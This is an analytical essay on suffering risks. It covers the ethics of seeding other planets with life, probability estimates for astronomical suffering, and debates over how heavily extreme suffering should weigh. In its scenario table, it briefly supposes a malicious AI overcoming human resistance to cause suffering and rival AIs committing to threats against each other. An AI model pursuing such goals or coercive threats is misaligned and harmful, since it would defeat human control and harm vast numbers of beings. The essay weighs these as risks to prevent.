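The philosopher Gary O'Brien argued against panspermia in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022), before his work on the long-term future of animals. He argues that humans are unlikely ever to see the results of a panspermia mission, so it needs some justification other than human welfare. He expects the overall value to be negative if sentient animals evolve, because natural selection tends to produce scarcity and conflict on any planet. He adds that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that nobody could fulfil these duties to animals on a distant planet. This second argument doesn't require suffering to outweigh happiness, but it does assume duties to animals that may not exist for billions of years.

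Sivula begins with the case in favour, which has four premises:

1. Life could last much longer in other planetary systems than on Earth.
2. It is better for life to exist than not to exist.
3. Life may be rare in the galaxy.
4. Humanity may die out before it can send life anywhere else.

The strength of this case depends on what has value and how common life is. The table summarises Sivula's initial assessment, which leaves out the harm that seeding might do.

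| What has value | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Humans** | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case |
| **Complex or sentient life** | Strong case | Strong case | Weak case, unless life from Earth is special |
| **All living things** | Very strong case | Stronger if diversity matters | Unclear |

If life on a seeded planet could suffer, the planet could be much worse than a dead one. Without that possibility, the worst a mission could do is waste resources. Sivula concludes that humanity should not seed planets until research has settled some of the empirical questions. In his 2025 dissertation, *Essays in space ethics*, he still urges caution about contamination.

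Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, compare biocentrism, which values life for its own sake, with welfarism, which values only how well lives go. According to Koberlein's summary of their discussion in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* (2025), biocentrists may want as much life as possible or may care more about its variety. Sandberg says he leans towards one of the two views and Soryl towards the other.

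A simple formula shows where the two views part. Suppose a mission seeds N planets and each is worth b just for having life. If sentient animals evolve on a share p of them, with total welfare w per planet, the value of the mission is

N(b + pw)

A strict biocentrist values life regardless of its welfare, and so wants to seed as many planets as possible. For a strict welfarist, who counts only welfare, the mission is good if the animals' net welfare is positive and terrible if it is negative. Seeding more planets increases the benefit or harm without helping anyone find out which it will be.

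Soryl and Sandberg propose a moratorium until people can predict the long-term results better. They acknowledge that waiting has a drawback. Centauri Dreams reports their estimate that the expansion of the universe puts three galaxies, with about a billion potentially habitable planets, out of reach every year. However, billions of galaxies are within reach, so a century's delay would lose less than a millionth of them. The risk that humanity dies out first is a better reason to hurry. But waiting keeps open the option of launching later, and a mission can't be recalled once it has left.

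### Wilderness, rescue and digital minds

Some people think a living planet has value whatever its animals feel. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell asks readers whether they would rather create a world with life or one without it, and expects most to choose life. But the choice is less obvious if readers also know that most of the animals will starve or get eaten soon after birth. Respect for wilderness can also be a reason not to seed other planets with life. The philosopher Holmes Rolston thinks that even lifeless planets such as Jupiter deserve respect as they are.

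Another objection is that anyone who opposes wildlife on other planets should also want to destroy it on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* answers that someone can oppose having a child in order to abandon it and still not want to kill orphans. Existing animals generally try to stay alive, and killing them would be a separate wrong.

Later generations might be able to help the animals. O'Brien thinks substantially reducing wild-animal suffering would probably require genetic editing and a much better understanding of ecosystems, both likely at least decades away. People on a terraformed Mars could try this. Descendants with faster spacecraft could also reach a seeded planet long before any animals evolved there. But one of the main reasons for sending microbes is to preserve life if humanity dies out, and in that case nobody would be left to help.

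Tomasik raises a different doubt about the importance of panspermia. He expects a civilisation that could seed planets to also send out self-replicating machines, so most life in space would be digital. O'Brien estimates that Earth has between ten trillion and a quadrillion or more wild vertebrates, while Bostrom's figures allow for 10^25 emulated human minds around a single star, ten billion times O'Brien's quadrillion. Some of those digital minds might be simulated wild animals, but biological wildlife would be a tiny part of such a future.

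That comparison assumes that digital minds can feel and that someone builds them. Panspermia needs neither advanced AI nor a lasting civilisation, and a wealthy enthusiast might be able to launch the microbes within decades.

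## How the scenarios compare and how likely they are

The six main scenarios depend on very different conditions. The table sets out what each one needs and what would rule it out.

| Scenario | Must anyone want the suffering? | Technology needed | Must non-biological minds be conscious? | What would rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruel or vengeful rulers | Yes | Obedient AI that can keep a regime in power | Only for the largest versions | No such ruler gains lasting power, or the AI refuses |
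| Malicious AI | Yes, the AI does | AI able to overcome human resistance | Only for the largest versions | No powerful AI ever has a goal of causing suffering |
| Threats between AIs | Only as a way to apply pressure | Rival AIs able to bind themselves to a threat | Only for the largest versions | One AI has no rivals, or nobody carries out a threat |
| Conscious simulations | No | Enormous computing power | Yes | Programs can't feel, or models that feel nothing work as well |
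| Digital workers | No | Digital minds able to do most work | Yes | Programs can't feel, or owners choose workers that don't suffer |
| Wildlife on other worlds | No | Small interstellar probes or terraforming | No | Nobody seeds other planets, or animals never evolve there |

If programs can't feel anything, simulations and digital workers aren't s-risks, and only the wildlife scenario is unaffected. Rulers, malicious AIs and threats would still be dangerous, but their victims would have to be humans or other animals, which are much harder to produce in astronomical numbers than copies of a program.

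All six scenarios also require enormous resources, either other planets or computers far larger than any today, and all assume that nobody able to stop the suffering does so. Some conditions make one scenario less likely but another more likely. An AI without rivals has nobody to threaten, but it could lock in cruel goals more easily. Competition among many powers makes a single tyranny less likely but threats more likely.

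### Risk factors

Guessing the probability of a single scenario is highly speculative, so Baumann looks for conditions that would make s-risks in general more likely or more severe. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), he borrows the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. Bad government doesn't cause an earthquake, but it can hamper the response and so increase the damage. He lists four factors:

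- advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks
- weak security and law enforcement, which leave dangerous people free to act
- polarisation and diverging values, which make compromise harder

Baumann worries most about several of these factors occurring together, because good conditions in one area can partly make up for bad ones in another. Hatred between groups can do only limited damage without advanced technology, and advanced technology is less dangerous if people are trying to prevent s-risks. Suppose each factor alone would triple the risk. All four together would then raise it 81-fold if their effects multiply, or ninefold if they only add up. Nobody has data showing which is closer, but technology is more like a precondition than one factor among four, since a civilisation that could neither leave Earth nor build digital minds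 would have trouble causing an s-risk however badly it behaved.

The list applies better to deliberate harm than to harm through indifference. A peaceful society with effective police, for example, could run billions of miserable digital workers if nearly everyone agreed that the workers didn't matter.

### Published estimates

Very few people have published estimates, and they were mostly estimating different things. 80,000 Hours explains part of the problem in its profile of s-risks. It thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, especially if many more individuals live a variety of lives. But people often use "s-risk" for outcomes worse than human extinction, and 80,000 Hours guesses that the probability of those is "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction". It adds that this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people worldwide work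 explicitly on the problem.

In his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni similarly writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The Center has no obvious reason to play s-risks down. However, his statement covers only the worst s-risks, and he gives no numerical estimate.

Two other estimates concern the overall value of the future. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, scored about twenty arguments for and against a good future. Anthis then combined the scores in several ways and reported how often the total was positive or negative. In Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compared the future people should expect with the best one they could feasibly achieve.

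| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours (undated) | Outcomes worse than extinction | Much less likely than extinction | The organisation's guess |
| DiGiovanni (2023) | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | Informal judgement |
| Saad (2023) | Thousands of large simulations with conscious minds, if technological progress continues | About 45% | Two personal probabilities multiplied |
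| Anthis (2022) | Value of human expansion into space | Highly negative 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30% | Personal scores for each argument, combined in different ways |
| Forethought (2025) | Value of the future if humanity survives this century | Under 10% of the best feasible future | MacAskill's judgement |

None of these figures is the probability of an s-risk under either of the usual definitions. Saad's 45% covers simulations that might be small or happy. The 30% in the row for Anthis is the share of scoring methods that gave a highly negative total, not the chance of a terrible future, and Anthis advises taking all such estimates "with golf balls of salt". MacAskill's figure is about how much good people might miss. He would consider a future at 5% of the best feasible value a huge loss, but it might contain very little suffering.

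An event can be much less likely than extinction and still account for most of the expected suffering. Suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering, and a worst-case future with a probability of one in a thousand contains a million units. The worst case then adds 1,000 units to the expected total, and the typical future adds about 1. DiGiovanni says that the case for focusing on worst outcomes assumes numbers roughly like these, and that it fails if the worst cases are too improbable to matter in practice.

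### Many routes to the same outcome

Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each scenario is improbable, the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. People tend to underestimate such probabilities. In experiments, they have even judged the chance that at least one of several events will happen to be lower than the chance of one of those events alone, which is logically impossible.

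If there are n independent routes, each with probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For the six scenarios in the first table, it would be 5.9%. These results depend almost entirely on the 1% figure, which nobody has derived from anything. At 0.1% each, ten routes give about 1%, and at 0.01%, about 0.1%.

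The routes are also not independent, because most share premises such as conscious computers. The next table keeps each route's overall probability at 1% but assumes that all ten need the same condition.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | Chance of at least one route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
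| 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

A shared premise matters a lot only if it is improbable, so doubts about machine consciousness weaken the argument less than one might expect. But someone who estimated 1% per route by assuming that computers can be conscious, and who gives that assumption a 50% chance of being true, would need to halve every estimate, which lowers the total to 4.8%.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead in the other direction, because a story with many vivid steps often seems more plausible than a vague one, even though each extra step makes it less likely. Suppose every route needs five things to go wrong in turn. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, a single route has a probability of about 3%, and the chance that at least one of ten independent routes happens is about 27%. If each step has a 20% chance, the chance for ten routes falls to about 0.3%. Few people could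 say with any confidence whether a step such as "the rival AI carries out its threat" has a 50% or a 20% chance.

So the argument is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks by rejecting one scenario at a time, but it can't supply the probability.

### The case that s-risks are negligible

Hardly anyone wants enormous suffering for its own sake, and most people try to be happy and avoid pain. 80,000 Hours suggests that this asymmetry might keep s-risks rare. Beings that can suffer may also be able to protect themselves, for example by leaving a bad situation or trading with others. There is also no direct evidence that an s-risk has ever happened, which DiGiovanni lists among the general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable.

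Wealth should also help, because being kind requires less sacrifice from people who have plenty. A civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could presumably do its research without causing pain and keep its workers contented.

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) gives a more surprising reason for optimism. He argues that competition favours patience rather than selfishness, though many people expect it to gradually eliminate empathy. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, because both need resources to influence the result. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones, and people who care about government in a hundred years will use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win today. Christiano therefore expects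 that in a thousand years most influence will belong to those who care about the distant future.

Christiano believes that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic, since few of them expect to be there. He expects a compromise between all of humanity's long-term values to be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, but probably not by a factor of 1,000. He also thinks altruists with even 1% of the resources might create most of the value, because selfish people have little reason to create large numbers of happy minds.

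Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, expects by symmetry that hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible would be as energy-efficient as hardware designed to produce as much pain as possible. If he is right, and future people spend a thousand times as much energy on creating happiness as on creating suffering, they will create a thousand times as much happiness as suffering.

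One objection is that the worst pains people know seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* describes Shulman's evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in one moment, for instance to a predator, but in one moment it can gain at most a chance of one pregnancy. Natural selection would therefore have favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. A designed mind would not have to inherit this imbalance.

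Other critics object to the method of reasoning. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, examines the worry that the effects of present actions on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. If so, the expected value of those actions may depend mostly on their near-term effects, however large the future is. That would be a problem for anyone trying to prevent an s-risk, but it wouldn't mean that the risk is small.

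Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes is also dangerous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that the man is honest, so the mugger offers two thousand times the money. Whatever probability Pascal names, the mugger can name a reward large enough to outweigh it. A person who reasons this way will do anything for whoever claims the largest stakes, and arguments about suffering risks raise the same problem when they cite stakes such as "10^54 years of torture".

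How far this objection applies depends on the probabilities. If an s-risk had a probability of 1%, working to prevent it would be no stranger than insuring a house against fire. But what matters to any one person is the chance that their own work makes the difference. If the risk is 1% and one person's career removes a ten-millionth of it, the chance that the career prevents the catastrophe is one in a billion. The objection is somewhat persuasive at such small probabilities, although it applies equally to voting in a large country, which many people consider worthwhile.

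### Replies to the optimists

The weakest part of the optimistic case is the step from good wishes to good results. Anthis points out that factory farming and wild animal suffering, probably the two largest sources of suffering today, are arguably unintentional. That fits the claim that people want good things more than bad ones, but it also suggests that their wishes have a limited effect on how much suffering there is. The beings most at risk may be small, strange minds created and controlled by someone else, with no way to leave and nothing to offer in trade.

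Wealth alone doesn't solve this. If painless methods add 1% to the cost of a digital worker, they still add 1% in an economy a trillion times larger, and an owner who uses them still has to compete with owners who don't. EU egg farmers, for example, are far richer than medieval peasants were, but they still keep a third of their hens in cages.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, takes on Christiano's argument directly. If competition rewards patience, it rewards patient fanatics too. The Nazis planned for a thousand years, and someone who wants enemies to suffer forever cares about the distant future by definition. Crawford models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

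dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which the group's values spread, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows as long as its values spread faster than average.

Suppose altruists who care about the long term begin as 1% of the population and their values spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for everyone else. After ten units of time they make up about 60% of the population, and eventually almost all of it. If there is also a group of fanatics that starts at only 0.2% but spreads at 1.8, the altruists peak at just over 20%, when the fanatics already make up half the population. After 20 units of time, the altruists are back to about 1%.

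The rates are invented, and Crawford admits that it is implausible for one fanatical group to spread faster than the altruists forever. Fanatical movements have tended to grow quickly in frightening times and then collapse. In another version of the model, some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the altruists, but no group keeps its lead, so the altruists come out ahead. However, a small group willing to seize power can have influence far out of proportion to its size. Altruists may also hesitate to take drastic action because they know how much could go wrong. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to estimate the probability that the future will be good.

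In the discussion below his essay, Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during a transition to intelligent machines, and said he was more than 50% but less than 90% confident that humanity would handle it.

Knutsson argues that Shulman's symmetry is hard to test because nobody knows what a unit of pleasure is. He compares the question to asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain used energy equally well, the hardware for pain might be easier to design. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether extreme pleasures exist at all. If pleasure is mainly relief from needs and desires, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content. In any case, equal efficiency would only show that happiness can outweigh suffering in total, and the total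 amount of suffering could still be large.

### Are bad futures easier to reach?

Several of these writers claim that terrible futures are easier to reach than very good ones. Anthis calls this the complexity asymmetry and compares it to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. A flourishing civilisation might need justice, beauty, friendship and freedom as well as pleasure, and could fail if any were missing, whereas pain alone can make a life terrible. Althaus and Gloor imagine a brain that forms by chance in empty space and lasts a few seconds. Many people would be troubled if it were in agony, but few would care much if it were blissful, because its bliss would have no connection to anyone's life.

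This is a good argument that the best futures are rare, but a much weaker one that terrible futures are common, because most ways of failing produce neither. An AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips would create nothing people value, but if it had no use for minds, nobody would suffer. Random processes may produce agony more often than a good life, but people don't choose their futures at random, and most of them are trying to avoid agony.

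### The ratio of a million to one

How optimistic is it reasonable to be? Althaus and Gloor report that some notable members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, privately put the ratio of expected future happiness to expected future suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor reject this as much too high. They accept that the ratio is greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they suspect that a few wonderful futures account for most of the expected happiness, so the median future could be much worse than the average. (If nine futures out of ten were worth −1 and the tenth were worth 1,000, the average would be about 99 and the median would be −1.)

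Their main objection is that such an extreme ratio leaves no room for mistakes or for dangers that nobody has thought of. The effect of a little doubt is easy to calculate. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the ratio is a million to one but gives a 1% chance to its being only ten to one, with the same amount of happiness either way. For each unit of happiness, the expected suffering is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

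The ratio falls to about 1,000 to 1, and almost all the expected suffering comes from the 1% chance of being wrong. To keep the ratio near a million, the forecaster would have to be more than 99.999% sure, which is hard to justify about anything a billion years away. Unknown factors might also produce unexpected happiness, but only an enormous amount of it would do much to restore the ratio.

Even if the ratio of a million to one is correct, it would not rule out an s-risk under Daniel's absolute definition, because a millionth of a future as large as those Bostrom describes is still far more than all of human history.

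## How much weight extreme suffering should get

A future with a million times as much happiness as suffering would be wonderful if the two count equally, but terrible if it includes torture and nothing can make up for that. People disagree about which view is right, mostly for moral reasons but partly because they disagree about how much more intense the worst pains are than ordinary ones, which is a question of measurement.

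### Health states worse than death

Health economists have long put numbers on misery, and many use the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Its newer version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 3,125 health states. Each country has its own set of values for these states, which researchers get by asking the public to make trade-offs, as *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries* explains.

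In a time trade-off, a participant decides how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. Someone who answers four years gives the state a value of 0.4, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. If the participant would rather die than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before it. If six healthy years then seem as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the state, the state gets a value of (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4.

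The worst state has extreme problems of all five kinds. *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* reports its value as −0.594 in the UK, −0.530 in France and −0.205 in Germany, and *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)* reports −0.573 in the United States. At the American value, about seven months of full health would make up for a year in the worst state. If that is right, even extreme pain combined with extreme anxiety or depression would be outweighed by an equal period of full health.

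There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The method can't produce a value below −1, because a participant who gives up all ten healthy years has none left to trade. It therefore can't record the opinion that balancing a year of agony would take a century of good health. The results also depend heavily on which value set is used. *Scale agreement, ceiling and floor effects, construct validity, and relative efficiency* reports that an older American set puts the worst state at only −0.103, and *Health-related quality of life measured using the EQ-5D–5L* uses a British set with a minimum of −0.281.

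Changing the questionnaire from three severity levels to five moved the results in opposite directions in the two countries. In England, the share of states rated worse than dead fell from 34.6% to 5.1%, according to *Valuing health‐related quality of life*. In the United States, it rose from 4.1% to 19.8%, according to *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*. Changes in people's tolerance of illness are unlikely to explain such large, opposite shifts. Most participants are also only imagining the worst state, which is an illness and not torture.

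### The heavy-tail hypothesis

Doctors often ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Taken literally, such a scale implies that the worst possible pain is only ten times as intense as a pain rated 1. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy argue in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) that the real range is at least a hundredfold, for pleasure as well as pain, and that the extremes are common enough to matter. (In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values turn up more often than they would in a bell curve.)

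On some specialised pain scales, intensity rises faster than the numbers do. On one for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, suggested that one sting at each point on his index equals ten at the point below. Ten honey bee stings would then equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings would equal one bullet ant sting.

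Gómez-Emilsson and Percy tested the idea with answers from 97 people who took an online survey in 2019. Participants described their most painful experiences, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and said how many times worse the worst was than the second worst. The median answer was two, as it was for the equivalent question about pleasures. If intensity halved with each step down from the worst pain, the worst would be more than 100 times as intense as the pain seven steps below it.

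The answers also suggest that people run out of room at the top of the scale. Someone who rates two pains 10 and 8 implies that the first is 1.25 times as bad as the second, but may say it was twice as bad. For pain, 86% of participants gave a ratio larger than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale evenly up to about 8 or 9 and squeeze everything worse into the last point or two.

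The evidence for the full hypothesis is thin. A ratio of two between the worst and second-worst pain fits an ordinary ten-point range if most people have had only one severe pain, which they rate 10, and nothing else above 5. The claim about seven steps assumes that the gaps stay just as large further down. In simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution matched the answers better than a bell curve, but the researchers first rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the distribution's shape, not the width of its range. People may also exaggerate or misremember the worst moment of their lives.

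If the hypothesis is true, a small minority may bear most of the world's pain. For example, if one sufferer in 100 is in pain 100 times as intense as everyone else's, that person bears slightly more than half of the group's total. An earlier essay, Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, points out that this matters to most ethical systems because they give some weight to preventing suffering. But the hypothesis doesn't settle whether happiness can outweigh the worst pain, because even pain a million times as bad is still finite.

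### From equal weight to no weight for happiness

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the main positions in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Classical utilitarians want to maximize total happiness minus total suffering. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight, and Ord distinguishes four versions by how much more. The word "lexical" in some of their names refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

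| View | Is happiness good in itself? | Can it outweigh a pinprick? | Can it outweigh extreme suffering? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Classical utilitarianism** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Weak negative** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it takes more |
| **Lexical threshold** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Lexical** | Yes, but it only breaks ties | No | No |
| **Absolute** | No | No | No |

Ord tests the two most extreme views by imagining a utopia full of love and excitement, whose inhabitants may lose every pleasure except muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would not mind, because nobody would suffer. A lexical negative utilitarian would mind, but would still accept this loss for everyone to save one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn. Ord calls both views "devastatingly callous".

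Some philosophers accept a version of the last row. On what they call minimalist views, a life or a world can only be better by containing less of what is bad. Magnus Vinding once believed that the absence of sentient life was tragic, but later came to reject classical utilitarianism. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding says he held the old belief mainly because he wanted to be consistent. He now sees nothing in excitement or gratitude that makes either a true opposite of suffering, and in the Center's reply to the evolutionary argument he asks what justifies treating them as opposites. Clark Wolf holds a position in between. According to the Center's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, Wolf thinks happiness is good but can't cancel out pain.

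Minimalists also point to what the alternatives imply. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives worth 100 units each, a total of a trillion. In another world, a billion people live in torment, at −1,000 each, and a vast number have lives barely worth living, at 0.01 each. If there are more than 200 trillion of these barely good lives, the second world has the higher total and so ranks as better. This is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and giving suffering extra weight doesn't remove it. If suffering counts a thousandfold, the number of barely good lives needed rises to about 100 quadrillion.

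Classical utilitarians must accept this result or find a principled way around it. But the result is as much an objection to adding up welfare in general as to equal weighting, and someone could avoid it by denying that lives barely worth living add much value. Few people would conclude from it that joy has no value.

### Suffering that nothing can offset

The threshold view attracts more support, because it lets people accept a pinprick for a good life and still refuse torture at any price. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, derives a version of it from other principles in *The weight of suffering* (2022). Leaving out some structural assumptions, the argument runs roughly like this:

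1. Some population of awful lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. Adding happy lives, however many and however good, makes things worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them.
3. So for any happy population, there is a number of slightly bad lives that it can't make up for.
4. The awful lives are worse than those slightly bad ones, so the happy population can't make up for them either.

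The second premise is easy to accept, and most people who add up welfare already accept it. The first relies on the threshold, so anyone who thinks that enough mild misery is worse than any given amount of torment will reject it.

A different argument, from 2025, begins by separating utilitarianism from the assumption that enough happiness can outweigh any harm. One can judge acts by their consequences, count only welfare, treat everyone impartially, add up the results and want the best total without assuming that a single ordinary number can represent welfare. For example, one could describe a world by two figures, the number of cases of extreme suffering and the net amount of everything else. Both can be added across people. On this ranking, a world with fewer cases of extreme suffering is always better, and the second figure matters only when two worlds have the same number of cases.

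That shows only that the view is consistent. The case for its truth is a thought experiment. In it, a perfectly rational and well-informed person cares only about their own experiences and will live through everyone's life in turn. They are offered a trade: 70 years of the worst possible torture, followed by any amount of bliss. The argument's author would refuse, and thinks an ideally rational version of themselves would too. If so, no amount of happiness can offset that much suffering.

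The argument is also meant to make the threshold seem less arbitrary. As suffering approaches the threshold, the happiness needed to compensate for it rises without limit. If the threshold is 100, for example, suffering of intensity s might need s/(100 − s) units of happiness. That is 1 unit at an intensity of 50, 9 units at 90 and 9,999 units at 99.99.

A person might refuse the offer even if no threshold exists. Someone who turns down a thousand years of bliss, or a trillion, may be unable to imagine the difference. Some number of years might be enough to outweigh the suffering but be too big to picture.

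### The sequence argument

Ord's main argument against thresholds starts with a pain as bad as torture and reduces it in barely distinguishable steps until only a pinprick is left. If each pain is only a finite number of times as bad as the next, then torture is only a finite number of times as bad as a pinprick. A happy year can make up for a pinprick, so enough happiness can make up for torture.

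The sequence doesn't have to be very long. If the worst pain is 100 times as intense as the mildest and each step changes the intensity by 5%, the sequence has 95 steps. Even if every step made the pain ten times as bad morally, torture would be 10^95 times as bad as the mildest pain, which is enormous but finite.

A related version compares suffering only with suffering. If a pain is made slightly milder but 100,000 times as many people feel it, the outcome seems worse. Starting from one person being tortured, enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that a vast number of people with dust specks in their eyes is worse. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say either that one of the steps did not make things worse, or that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C.

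The compensation curve in the 2025 argument doesn't avoid the problem. Although the curve rises smoothly, any noticeable increase in suffering that crosses the threshold still raises the required compensation from finite to infinite. Critics gave the example of two futures. The first contains 70 years of suffering above the threshold and a trillion happy people. The second contains an hour less of that suffering, but the trillion people all suffer just below the threshold. On a strict threshold view, the second future is better. The author agreed that this was a serious problem and became noticeably less confident that some suffering is impossible to offset.

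A defender might answer that pain itself could jump at some point. Many people can sit comfortably in water at 35 degrees, but a few degrees more soon makes it unbearable. However, the nerves that detect heat respond more strongly as the temperature rises, so pain seems to increase steeply rather than jump, and a steep increase is not enough to produce an infinite difference.

Thresholds also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. If extreme suffering is infinitely worse than anything else, then even a tiny reduction in its probability matters more than any amount of ordinary happiness. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would first have to work out which was less likely to lead to extreme suffering, and could consider taste only if the probabilities were exactly equal.

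The sequence argument seems strong enough to make a true threshold unlikely. It does much less to weaken the conclusion that defenders of a threshold care about, which is that no achievable amount of happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support 10^54 years of life. If torture were 10^95 times as bad as a pinprick and a happy year could make up for only one pinprick, the universe would be far too small to contain enough happiness, even though the amount needed would be finite. In practice, the conclusion depends on how fast badness rises along the sequence, which the argument doesn't establish.

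### Ord's other objections

Weak negative utilitarianism avoids the sequence argument, but Ord doubts that it makes sense. Saying that suffering counts double requires a common unit for suffering and happiness. If the unit is moral importance, equal amounts of the two count equally by definition. The only alternative Ord can think of is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing.

Ord's main objection is that giving suffering extra weight can make a trade morally bad even when it leaves everyone better off by their own standards. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, as people do when they train for a race or stay hungry until the end of a film. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, this trade is bad, and one ought to stop people from making it.

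This is a good objection to giving suffering extra weight within one person's life. It is weaker when the tortured minds and the happy ones are different individuals, as they would be in the trades that matter most for s-risks. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, objected to outweighing pain with pleasure, and "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Someone could let people trade suffering for happiness in their own lives and still give extra weight to suffering that benefits only others.

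Ord also argues that many forms of negative utilitarianism imply that most people would be better off dead, so that saving lives in hospitals does harm. He repeats R. N. Smart's 1958 objection that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world. Ord suggests that the intuition behind the view may really be about helping whoever is worst off. One can test this by asking whether it would be better to spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or to give a wretched person some happiness. Anyone who chooses the wretched person cares at least partly about who benefits, and would still have reason to give s-risks priority, because the victims would be among the worst-off beings who ever lived.

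Several writers have answered Ord at length. Knutsson complains that Ord makes strong claims without caveats and doesn't point readers to work that disputes them. Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022) accuses Ord of misrepresenting both the theory and Popper, but on Popper, Ord does say that he was not a negative utilitarian and meant the principle only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The complaint about one-sidedness is fairer. Ord calls negative utilitarianism a non-starter among mainstream philosophers, but Mogensen's argument shows that at least the threshold version follows from premises that many of them would find plausible.

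### How much happiness people ask for

Surveys can show whether giving suffering extra weight is an unusual opinion, but not whether it is right. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if they are being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average was 76%, or about three happy people for each tortured one. Other participants considered a world in which everyone alternates between the two states, and said on average that people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

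Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. A later study of 278 people therefore used mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average fell to 62% for people and 60% for time, about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. The most common answer was 51%, which is what a classical utilitarian would say.

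Another of the studies, with 356 participants, casts doubt on whether such percentages are exchange rates. It used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. If every unit counted equally, the happiness and suffering in a world would balance at roughly the values in the last column below.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy, on average | Break-even share with equal weight |
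| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 50% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 1% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 50% |

In the second row, participants accepted far less happiness than equal weighting requires. With 82% of people at +1 and 18% at −100, the average is about −17. Participants noticed the change in intensity but adjusted their answers far too little, much as people in other studies offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

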